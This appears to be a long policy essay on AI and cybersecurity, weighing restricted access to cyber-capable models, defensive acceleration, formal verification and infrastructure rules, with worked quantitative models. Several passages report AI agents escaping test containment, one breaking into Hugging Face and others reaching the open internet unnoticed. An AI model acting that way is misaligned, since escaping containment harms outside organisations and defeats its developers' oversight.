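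These schemes now restrict particular functions more than whole models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. Security professionals have been able to apply for one since October, and Glasswing members move to one of them. Everyone else gets models whose safeguards block most cyber work. The head start therefore depends on both who passes the vetting and how well the safeguards work.

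OpenAI calls this opportunity the "defender's window". Its policy blueprint of 21 October 2026, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, defines the window as a brief period when rapid advances in AI can give defenders a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage. Besides its proposals on access, OpenAI wants governments to require model developers, the services that host models, the businesses that build on them and their users to secure the systems they control.

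A diagram in OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to automated repair, defines the window more precisely as the gap between the defences that organisations have deployed and the capability that is widely available. By this definition, a bank that has permission to use the best model but nobody to run it has no head start, because only deployed defences count. OpenAI labels the diagram's curves as illustrations, not measurements or forecasts.

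Developers of open-weight models can also give some users access first, but only until they publish the weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and spent the time on its own safeguards, so the delay was more a final check than a head start for defenders.

### When a company holds a model back

Companies decide when to restrict a model by setting capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. By then OpenAI was preparing for every new model to reach that level. Its models' score on a set of practice hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

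OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it. A Critical model can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing every stage. It also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because it can do harm from inside the laboratory. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions, which do not require outside approval.

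OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra and that it had paused some internal development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the pause covered some training of Astra and later versions while OpenAI strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment controls. The agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests a few weeks before the announcement.

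On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly with the stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026), only 27 days after announcing the pause. The pause did little for outside defenders because it slowed work on a model they could not yet use, but it gave OpenAI time to build the safeguards that a later head start would depend on. OpenAI admitted that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would also block some legitimate security work.

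The April 2025 version of the framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

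A clause like this makes sense if restriction is meant to provide a head start, since that ends once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. But the clause's baseline for risk rises whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, so it permits the gradual erosion of standards that GovAI described. The thresholds are also too broad to show whether two models are equivalent. GLM-5.3 slightly outscores Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is far behind at exploiting them. The head start can therefore end for one skill before another, and a company that relaxed all its cyber safeguards at once would give up what remained of it.

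### The arithmetic of a head start

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work as well as on how long it lasts. Suppose they know of 1,000 flaws, and fix half of those remaining in every fixed period, which we can call the halving time. Then:

*flaws remaining = 1,000 × ½^(length of the head start ÷ halving time)*

If the number of flaws halves every three months, 500 remain after three months and 250 after six. The table uses head starts of four and seven months, roughly the range of measured lags between closed and open models, and adds a two-week delay like Z.ai's.

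| Halving time | Left after two weeks | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 900 | about 400 | about 200 |
| 12 months | about 970 | about 790 | about 670 |

Fast defenders do better with a four-month head start than slow defenders do with seven months. The slow group would need 16 months to get down to 400. The formula depends only on the ratio of the head start to the repair time, so doubling the speed of repair has the same effect as doubling the head start. Governments can pay for engineers and testing to speed up repair, but they can't control when a foreign laboratory publishes its next model.

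Delays in getting started shorten the head start. If an organisation needs two months to pass vetting, sign a contract and train its staff, a four-month head start leaves two months for repairs. Even at the faster rate, about 630 flaws remain.

The count can also make partial success look safer than it is, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a company has ten of these flaws, each equally likely to have a fix. At the faster rate, an average of four remain after four months and two after seven. The chance that none remains is 0.6% after four months and 11% after seven. If a single flaw is enough for a break-in, the later months of a head start matter more than the falling count suggests. But sensible defenders fix the worst flaws first, which makes the early months more valuable. The formula also leaves out the new flaws that new software brings.

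### Defenders outside the scheme

The table so far leaves out what would have happened without the restriction. If everyone had received the model at the same time, defenders would also have fixed flaws, possibly faster, because more of them would have had the model. A fairer comparison measures exposure in flaw-months. One flaw-month is one flaw left unfixed for one month while attackers have the model and could use it to find the flaw.

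Suppose that any restriction lasts four months, after which everyone has the model, and that the halving time is three months. At that rate a flaw stays open for 4.3 months on average, so releasing the model to everyone on the first day produces about 4,300 flaw-months of exposure.

| The first four months | Halving time in those months | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the model | 3 months | 4,300 flaw-months |
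| Only vetted defenders have it | 3 months | 1,700 flaw-months |
| Only vetted defenders have it | 12 months | 3,400 flaw-months |
| Vetted defenders and attackers have it | 12 months | 7,000 flaw-months |

In this model, shutting out many defenders shrinks the reduction in exposure from 60% to about 20%, but the restriction still helps as long as attackers are shut out too. If attackers have the capability from the first day and most defenders don't, exposure is over 60% higher than with open release. So the objection that restriction excludes defenders is much more serious when attackers already have an equivalent capability.

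Hugging Face became the standard example of an excluded defender when American models refused to help it investigate a break-in at the company. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, notes that its team had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and that using a Chinese model instead cut days of work to hours. Ondrejka complains more generally that attackers avoid the rules by using stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement and audit. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of a company that sells AI software to the military, and declares a commercial interest in the access rules.

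Supporters of restricted access can reply that most organisations don't need the model themselves. If the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, a clinic needs only the update. This works for shared products, but every organisation also has its own neglected passwords and badly set controls, which no software maker can fix from afar. Models that anyone can use may be good enough for much of that work. In Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*,

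 the example is a simple personal website. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked a publicly available model to check the site. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour.

Hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't run an advanced cyber model, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security companies that manage systems for many clients. This gives a small utility a head start it would not otherwise have. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that the plan also moves some of the burden of oversight onto the security companies, and that criminals already abuse the remote-management tools those companies use. Relying on them therefore gives attackers one more place to break in.

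### Leaks and diffusion

Widening access makes it harder to keep attackers out. If each approved organisation has a 0.5% chance of losing control of its login details during the head start, the chance of at least one loss is 22% with 50 organisations, roughly the size of the original Glasswing group, and 63% with 200. Ondrejka concedes that intruders can steal credentials to get verified access, and that an insider would choose a model with its safety controls off.

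A stolen login is less damaging than stolen weights. The developer of a closed model can notice strange requests and close the account, so the thief may get only a few days of use and everyone else keeps the head start. If someone copies the weights, the head start ends for good. Broad access can therefore preserve a head start if it runs through a monitored service, but not if the developer gives 200 organisations copies of the model.

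Capabilities can also escape a laboratory without anyone stealing a model. After OpenAI's agent reached Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported three more cases in which models had reached the open internet and interacted with outside systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed. Vetting customers does not prevent this, so the laboratory has to contain its models before it lets anyone else use them.

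Saxe objects more broadly that restriction is "a losing battle", because stopping the spread of these capabilities would take more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Saxe would offer closed models widely, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse, and put the effort into fixing the long-standing weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as exposed administration pages and outdated software.

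This is a strong argument against trying to keep capabilities from attackers permanently. But a head start needs only a delay, and supporters of restriction mostly accept that it will be short. Brockman acknowledges that after OpenAI began limiting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders, other companies released open-weight models only a few months behind. The formula suggests that a delay of a few months can be worth having if repairs are fast, but is worth little otherwise.

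The objection is harder to answer if the head start never existed. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. Finding many of the same bugs is a weaker capability than finding all of them cheaply, and Aisle was promoting its own product. Still, attackers may already have had part of the capability by other means, so a developer that counts its head start from the day it finished training may be starting the count too late.

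### A lead over a rival state

Anthropic's Glasswing announcement also argues that the new cyber capabilities are one more reason why the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The argument for a head start is separate, though people often confuse the two because both are about being ahead. A head start gives defenders an advantage over attackers, whatever country they are in, while a national lead gives one state an advantage over another in both attack and defence.

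Repairing a flaw in a widely used operating system protects hospitals in Ohio, Nairobi and Shanghai. That is a complete success for defenders, but it does little for an American lead over China. Keeping the flaw secret so that an intelligence agency can use it may widen that lead, but it leaves hospitals in all three places exposed.

The US government acted on the second kind of advantage in June 2026, when President Trump issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, days after releasing them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that Fable 5 was still unavailable two weeks later. By then OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners that the administration approved, but it objected to making this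 the normal process. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said that almost nobody in the industry believed the action against Anthropic had any factual basis.

The restrictions eased over the following months. By August GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, and by October Anthropic was listing Fable 5.1 among its generally available models. But while the directive kept Fable 5 offline, American defenders lost access to it along with the foreigners the directive named.

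The directive probably could not have denied China much. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either has such capabilities already or will have them in slightly less than a year. If China already has them, barring foreigners keeps the model from a hospital in an allied country without denying those capabilities to the most capable state attacker.

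Remler (2026), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a fuller case in *Red Lines* for treating Chinese AI as a threat to American security. Remler argues that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, that the Chinese state can compel any company to help it, and that the spread of Chinese systems abroad creates dependence that Beijing can exploit. But Remler thinks the size of America's lead over China is the wrong measure, because a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. In Remler's view, basing policy on rankings encourages complacency when the lead grows and defeatism when it narrows.

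There is one good reason to think a national lead could help defenders in general. Remler describes how Chinese developers train models on the outputs of better American ones, which lets them copy abilities at a fraction of the cost. If barring foreign users slowed this copying, open models would fall further behind, and criminals everywhere would have to wait longer for the same abilities. Most defenders might still not benefit, as an invented example shows.

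Suppose a country has a four-month lead and extends it to seven by barring foreigners from its best model. Criminals get an equivalent model when the lead runs out. Of every 100 hospitals in the world, 15 are in that country. Hospitals with the model halve their remaining flaws every three months, and those without it take 12 months to do the same. Without the ban, all 100 would have about 400 of every 1,000 flaws left when the criminals caught up. With the ban, the 15 at home have about 200 left and the 85 abroad have about 670. Although the lead is nearly twice as long, 85% of the hospitals face the criminals with two-thirds more flaws than they would have without the ban.

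Someone who gives special weight to one country's security might accept that result, and nobody could prove them wrong by measuring flaws. But they should defend it as a national advantage, not as a head start for defenders. Even for that country, the gain is smaller than it looks if its hospitals rely on software maintained abroad.

American companies have since widened access for some allies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November, describes giving advanced cyber models to NATO's communications agency. This helps the military alliance but not, for example, a clinic in a country outside it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) proposes that middle powers build on a network that already includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan to share threat information and support cross-border response teams. Remler's recommendations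 include monthly meetings with core allies and public risk assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours of release. Defenders in any country could use those assessments, whatever the size of the American lead.

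## The case for defensive acceleration: where the contest settles

Every head start ends, and once it does, attackers and defenders have much the same tools. Supporters of defensive acceleration want defenders to have the advantage at that point.

The best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. According to Fortune (2023), his *My techno-optimism* (2023) was a 10,000-word response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called the strategy d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others.

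### Buterin's argument

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for technologies that shift the balance towards defence without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks these aims belong together because free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy. If defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, and eventually an equilibrium in which the strongest rule.

He argues for the combination by considering what happens when each part is missing. If people accelerate everything and ignore defence, they live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking power to protect them and never giving it up. If they build defences under central control, the central authority may become the danger. If they try to slow technology down, they lose benefits that have been enormous on balance, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint has sometimes worked, as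 nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

By this standard, publishing a model's weights is a good idea only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A scheme like Project Glasswing favours defenders, but it lets one company decide who counts as a defender.

The case is persuasive because the alternatives are temporary, and once they end, people's safety depends on the defences built in the meantime. Restricting access gives a delay of months. If liability rules were not enough, Buterin would support a mechanism that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. But he calls this a stopgap too, because whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

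The case therefore depends on the long-run equilibrium. Buterin could be right even if defenders are losing this year and attacks are rising. But if attackers would still have the advantage after everyone had invested heavily in defence, speeding up defence would only reduce the losses.

Somebody also has to pay for the defences, but free software that everyone uses has no obvious paying customer. Buterin notes that when funders let the public choose which projects to support, visible applications do well while the obscure components they depend on get nothing. His remedy is deep funding, in which jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and AI models extend their answers to cases they didn't judge.

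Private investors have also backed the idea. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advertised a defensive acceleration programme at Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies. Founders get 12 weeks of living expenses, and in return Entrepreneur First gets an option to invest $250,000. This could produce security products that banks will buy, but it is less suited to paying for repairs to a free software component that earns no revenue.

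Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers will build hacking agents whatever developers do. Defenders, they argue, should therefore build capable ones first, confine them to monitored test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. The plan helps defenders only while the hacking agents stay confined, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that confinement can fail.

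### Why halfway is the worst place to stop

When both sides invest more, the balance between them can change even if their spending stays equal. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* illustrates this with a wall along a border. Invaders can go round a wall that covers half the border, so finishing it much more than doubles its value.

Software flaws behave similarly. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them, searching independently. Attackers find 100*p* flaws. Defenders have found a share *p* of those too and repair them, so attackers can use only the rest:

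*usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)*

If each side finds 10% of 100 flaws, attackers find ten, defenders have found one of those ten, and attackers can still use the other nine. If each side finds half, attackers can use 25. The number falls to nine when each side finds 90%, and to about one at 99%.

Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives attackers more to use. Later, defenders have found nearly all the flaws, and attackers run out of ones that only they know. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so looking for flaws does little to stop them. His argument holds in the model when each side finds 10% of the flaws, because defenders repair ten but deprive attackers of only one. But when each side finds 90%, defenders repair 90 and deprive attackers of 81.

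This gives supporters of acceleration a good reply to anyone who points to a rise in attacks, since in the model attacks rise before reaching a safe level. Halfway is also the worst point to stop in the model. If governments froze progress when each side could find half the flaws, attackers could keep using 25 of them until the freeze ended.

But a single usable flaw can be enough for a break-in. If each side's discovery of each flaw is an independent event, a 99% discovery rate still leaves a 63% probability that attackers have at least one flaw they can use. At 99.9%, the probability is about 10%. A defender who wants to prevent break-ins, rather than just reduce the number of usable flaws, needs to find nearly every flaw.

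### Fixes that never reach users

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw that both sides have found as harmless, which is true only on machines whose owners have installed the fix. If only 60% of the fixes that defenders find reach users, the formula becomes:

*usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − 0.6p)*

At 99%, an average of about 40 flaws now remain usable instead of one. That average is the same whether every machine gets a random 60% of the fixes or 60% of machines get all of them and the rest get none. The table uses the second case, which is closer to the difference between a bank and a neglected clinic.

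| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable on a machine with every fix | Usable on a machine with no fixes | Average, if 60% of machines have the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 40 |

As attackers and defenders both find more flaws, the number attackers can use rises and then falls on fully patched machines, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict, but only rises on machines that are never patched. When each side finds 10% of the flaws, a clinic that never updates its computers has only slightly more usable flaws than one that always does. When each side finds 99%, it has about 100 times as many.

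The average eventually falls, but only from a peak of about 42 to 40. To bring it back to nine at 99%, about 92% of fixes would have to reach users. If half or fewer reach them, the average never falls, and better tools keep helping attackers however good the tools become. So the optimistic result requires people to install fixes as well as find them. Even this version may be too favourable to defenders, because attackers can study a published patch and learn about a flaw they had missed.

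The model rests on three other important assumptions. One is that the two sides search independently, which may be too pessimistic. If they use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours defenders. At the halfway point, each side finds 50 flaws, and by chance they share 25. If similar tools raised the overlap to 40, attackers would find only ten flaws that defenders had missed. This is a reason to give defenders the same AI models that attackers use, since a different model of equal quality would find fewer of the same flaws.

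The assumption that attackers and defenders put in equal effort fits a popular web browser better than an abandoned program. Suppose the two sides search independently for the same 100 flaws. If defenders find 90% and attackers 50%, attackers can expect to have five they can use. If defenders find 50% and attackers 90%, that number rises to 45. When nobody maintains the software, defenders find nothing and attackers can use every flaw they discover.

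The final assumption, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, is false for almost any software still in development. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves therefore conclude that defence has a decisive advantage in the long run if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

### What the National Academies expect

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of American experts, also forecasts that attackers are likely to gain in the near term, but that AI may give defenders a fundamentally stronger position over the longer term.

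The consultation gives a different reason for the early advantage. AI can reduce the steps and time needed for an attacker's work, such as studying a target and finding a way in. Defensive work is harder to shorten because staff have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking the systems an organisation relies on.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually gain the advantage simply because both sides keep searching for vulnerabilities. But if the main obstacle is coordination, better search won't remove it, and defenders could stay behind for as long as their organisations are slow to act. The National Academies therefore say the later gain depends on sustained investment and coordination. They also think that defenders need new incentives to raise basic security across society, and that limits on access to models may give defenders time but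 are unlikely to last.

Advocates of defensive acceleration cite the early internet as a precedent. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies connected computers far faster than they learned to secure them. Major incidents then led to safer programming practices, a security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance. This history suggests that security can eventually improve, but much of the improvement came after the damage. The United States also depends on its computers much more now than it did then.

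The forecast is expert judgement, and the experts point out that no widely accepted method exists for tracking AI's cyber capabilities. So nobody can say how near the turning point is. A government that sees attacks rising can't tell from that alone whether it is approaching a peak or whether no peak will come.

### Proof instead of search

Searching for flaws can find nearly all of them, but the searcher never knows how many remain. Formal verification avoids this by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Ordinary tests run the program on chosen inputs, and fuzzing runs it on huge numbers of automatically generated ones, but a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

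The main obstacle to machine-checked proofs used to be labour. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. CompCert, a program that translates source code into machine code, took about three person-years.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 22 October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are components that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, and took the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports an average of nearly 1.5 million lines per library. No one will read that much, so confidence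 in the result depends on the proof checker and the statements it checked.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team started with 239 existing fuzz tests, which each feed inputs into part of a library and check that it doesn't crash. The team restated each check as a mathematical claim about all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote proofs that the program exits normally for all these inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. Claude also found and patched bugs, including some that had gone undetected for years.

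Attackers can often use memory errors to take control of a program, so ruling them out is a substantial gain. But the proofs cover only the code that those 239 tests reach, and only this kind of failure. They don't rule out, for example, a flaw that lets the wrong person log in without crashing the program. The team also assumed a simplified setup in which a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory runs on a RISC-V processor and a model of the Linux operating system. Claude failed to prove some of the targets, and Anthropic is publishing the unproved statements so that others can try.

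Most desktop computers and servers use x86, a processor design that is much more common than RISC-V and harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86. This removes one of the limits in principle, though for one program rather than 123 libraries.

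Tests of another verified program show these limits in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs exposed no memory errors in the application's own code. They did expose two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover, including one in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs in order to run. The proofs protected the code they covered, so attackers would have had to look for bugs outside it.

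Someone also has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification, the exact statement of what the software should do. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this work by reusing tests, which was possible because everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash. It is much harder to state exactly what a hospital's record system should let each member of staff see.

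*You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, published by Galois, a company that sells formal verification, suggests that security may no longer have to depend on the race to patch. This is plausible for new products, because a manufacturer can prove a property before anyone uses the product, and nobody has to install a fix later. But for machines already in use, a verified library arrives as an update like any other, and if only 60% of machines install it, the other 40% gain nothing from the proof.

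### New code

Writing more software offsets the gains from both proofs and repairs. Suppose a company adds 20 new flaws a year, and each year its engineers find and fix half of all the flaws present. The number left after each year's repairs settles at 20. If better tools let them fix 90% a year, it settles at about two. But if AI also leads the company to write so much more code that it adds nine times as many flaws, or 180 a year, the number left returns to 20. The National Academies also warn that hurried use of AI security tools may create new weaknesses in the systems the tools protect.

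Kleppmann (2025) has a good reply in *Prediction*: AI can supply a proof together with the code. A language model's tendency to make things up does little harm here, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would prefer such code to handwritten code. If this became normal practice, the number of new flaws could fall even as the amount of software grew.

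Formal verification isn't normal practice yet, and for most programs nobody has written the specification that a proof would need. A more modest use of the same methods already finds bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model restate one of the company's programs in mathematical form and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that proofs intended for use soon focus on widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting the verified version adopted. It recommends other measures for larger programs and when results are needed sooner.

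### Old systems

Old systems are a harder problem, because their owners may be unable to install a fix even when one exists. Many have been fairly safe until now because they were obscure. Zhuo and colleagues explain that skilled attackers were scarce and expensive, so they concentrated on valuable targets or on software that millions of people used. An AI agent can attack thousands of neglected systems at very little extra cost, and a few successes are enough to make the effort profitable. Once inside one, attackers may be able to reach more important systems connected to it.

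The damage can therefore spread to organisations that install every available fix. A hospital may keep its computers up to date and still suffer a break-in through an old heating controller on the same network. The hospital's exposure then depends on the controller, which belongs in the table's column for machines with no fixes.

Supporters of defensive acceleration have two replies. The first is sandboxing, which Buterin lists among the defences that are improving. It confines a program so that attackers who take it over can't easily reach anything else, and the hospital could isolate the controller in much the same way without repairing it. The second is Buterin's proposal to make owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for instance by hacking, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. That would give owners a strong reason, missing from the 60% model, to install fixes or retire old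 machines.

Liability suits a large company that has been putting off its updates much better than a village school, which may have no money for new machines or damages. For owners like the school, the policy would also need public funding.

### The years before the equilibrium

The remaining objection is that even if the contest ends well, there may be losses on the way. Buterin found a version of this the most compelling criticism of his first essay. People concerned about AI safety told him that his defences might be fine with half a century to build them, but superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, so society also had to slow the dangerous technology down. He responded with proposals on liability and computing power.

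The objection applies to ordinary cybercrime too, and the model shows how large the losses could be. The table assumes that the share of flaws attackers find rises from 10% to 90% over five years, that harm is proportional to the number of usable flaws, and that every fix reaches users. It compares defenders who keep pace with attackers to defenders who are always a year ahead and so find 99% of flaws in the fifth year.

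| Year | Share attackers find | Usable flaws, if defenders keep pace | Usable flaws, if defenders are a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 30% | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 70% | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Five-year total | | 85 | 45 |

If neither side had improved, there would have been nine usable flaws a year, or 45 over the five years. Defenders who keep pace therefore see almost twice as much harm in that time as they would have without the technology. If both sides then reach 99% and stay there, each later year brings eight fewer usable flaws than the original nine, and defenders make up the difference by the end of the tenth year.

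Defenders who are a year ahead end the five years no worse off than if nothing had changed, with the safe years still to come. This is the best argument for the "differential" in Buterin's phrase, because speeding up defence in particular can cancel most of the harm in the bad years, while speeding up both sides equally shortens them. Restricted access and defensive acceleration can therefore support each other, although the recent lag between closed and open models is shorter than a year.

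Even so, adding up the years this way assumes that later gains can make up for earlier losses. That is reasonable for thefts and outages from which the victims recover. The early internet's defenders could learn from major incidents because society recovered from the damage. But if an attack in the third year shut down a region's power and water for weeks, people would die, and having few usable flaws in the tenth year would not make up for their deaths.

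## The case for infrastructure rules: the worst case

Supporters of infrastructure rules want binding security duties for the organisations that provide power, water, health care and finance, and for their suppliers, because no number of years without a serious attack makes up for a blackout that kills people.

Failures in these services can spread because the services depend on one another. Water pumps need electricity, hospitals need both water and electricity, and repair crews need fuel and working phones. A hospital generator can cover a night without power but not a month, so a month-long blackout may do far more than thirty times the damage of a one-day blackout. Supporters think it is worth paying every year to make such an event less likely. If expected loss is the measure, a rule is worth its cost when:

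*reduction in the yearly chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the rule − ordinary losses it prevents*

Suppose security rules for a country's power companies cost $150 million a year and prevent $20 million a year in ordinary losses, and a disaster would cost $50 billion. To break even, the rules must lower the yearly chance of disaster by at least 0.26 percentage points. The table shows how that threshold changes with the assumptions.

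| | Ordinary losses prevented | Loss from the disaster | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 million | $50 billion | 0.26 points |
| AI halves ordinary losses | $10 million | $50 billion | 0.28 points |
| AI doubles ordinary losses | $40 million | $50 billion | 0.22 points |
| The disaster is twice as costly | $20 million | $100 billion | 0.13 points |

The case for these rules hardly depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders on average. Even evidence that AI had halved ordinary cybercrime would be a very weak argument against them. A critic would do better to argue that a disaster is extremely unlikely, or that the rules would do little to prevent one.

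### What AI could change about sabotage

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, considers how AI could make such a disaster more likely. Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far. The report still spends more space on how attackers might gain, because that outcome would be so destabilising, but Withers says the evidence for it isn't necessarily stronger.

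Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity, yet cyberattacks played only a modest part in the 2022 invasion. Withers argues that this is because sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Attackers have to gain access well before they use it, keep it secret, and guess which targets will matter. If AI greatly shortened this work, a state could choose its targets during a crisis and sabotage them when it wanted to.

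US agencies have confirmed that Chinese state hackers broke into American infrastructure networks, and they believe the hackers are preparing to cause disruption in a major crisis. At present, attackers usually have to send instructions to the systems they have broken into, and defenders can notice that traffic or cut it off. Stuxnet could work with little outside contact only because its makers had spent years studying the target. Withers warns that an AI system able to adapt by itself inside a network would leave defenders much less chance of catching an intruder this way.

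In September 2025, Withers described AI that could carry out a whole attack by itself as speculative. Such AI was no longer speculative a year later, when Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold, though Astra's safeguards mean that attackers don't automatically have this ability.

Disasters can also happen by accident. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia aimed at Ukrainian businesses in 2017, spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage. The average and the worst case are therefore partly linked. If each ordinary attack has a small chance of getting out of control, fewer attacks mean fewer accidental disasters. But a fall in ordinary crime does much less to reduce the danger from a state planning sabotage.

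### Why companies spend too little

Even a well-run company may spend less on security than society would want, because other people bear most of the loss when its service fails. Economists call such a loss an externality. Suppose an attack that blacks out a region for three days would cost the local power company $40 million in repairs and lost sales, and everyone else $2 billion. Suppose also that the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, and that a security upgrade costing $3 million a year would halve that chance.

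| | The company | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a blackout | $40 million | $2,000 million | $2,040 million |
| Expected yearly saving from the upgrade | $0.2 million | $10 million | $10.2 million |
| Yearly cost of the upgrade | $3 million | none | $3 million |
| Net yearly gain | −$2.8 million | $10 million | $7.2 million |

Society as a whole would gain more than three times what the upgrade costs, but the company would lose money by buying it, so even careful, well-informed managers might turn it down.

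Making the company pay for all the damage would help, but in this example it wouldn't make the upgrade worth buying. If the company's assets are worth $500 million, it can't pay more than that before it goes bankrupt. The upgrade then saves the company at most 0.5% of $500 million, or $2.5 million a year, which is less than the upgrade costs. Lawsuits can therefore work well for moderate harms but fail for the largest ones. Compulsory insurance might cover some of the damage the company can't pay for, but a direct duty to install the upgrade doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards.

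Ordinary data breaches also have externalities, so externalities alone would justify some security rules for nearly every business. The additional reason for stricter rules in power or water is the size of the possible loss.

### Organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the organisations slowest to adopt new technology, which they call trailing-edge organisations, are the most exposed. These organisations run old software, have too few security staff and install fixes late. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey which found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

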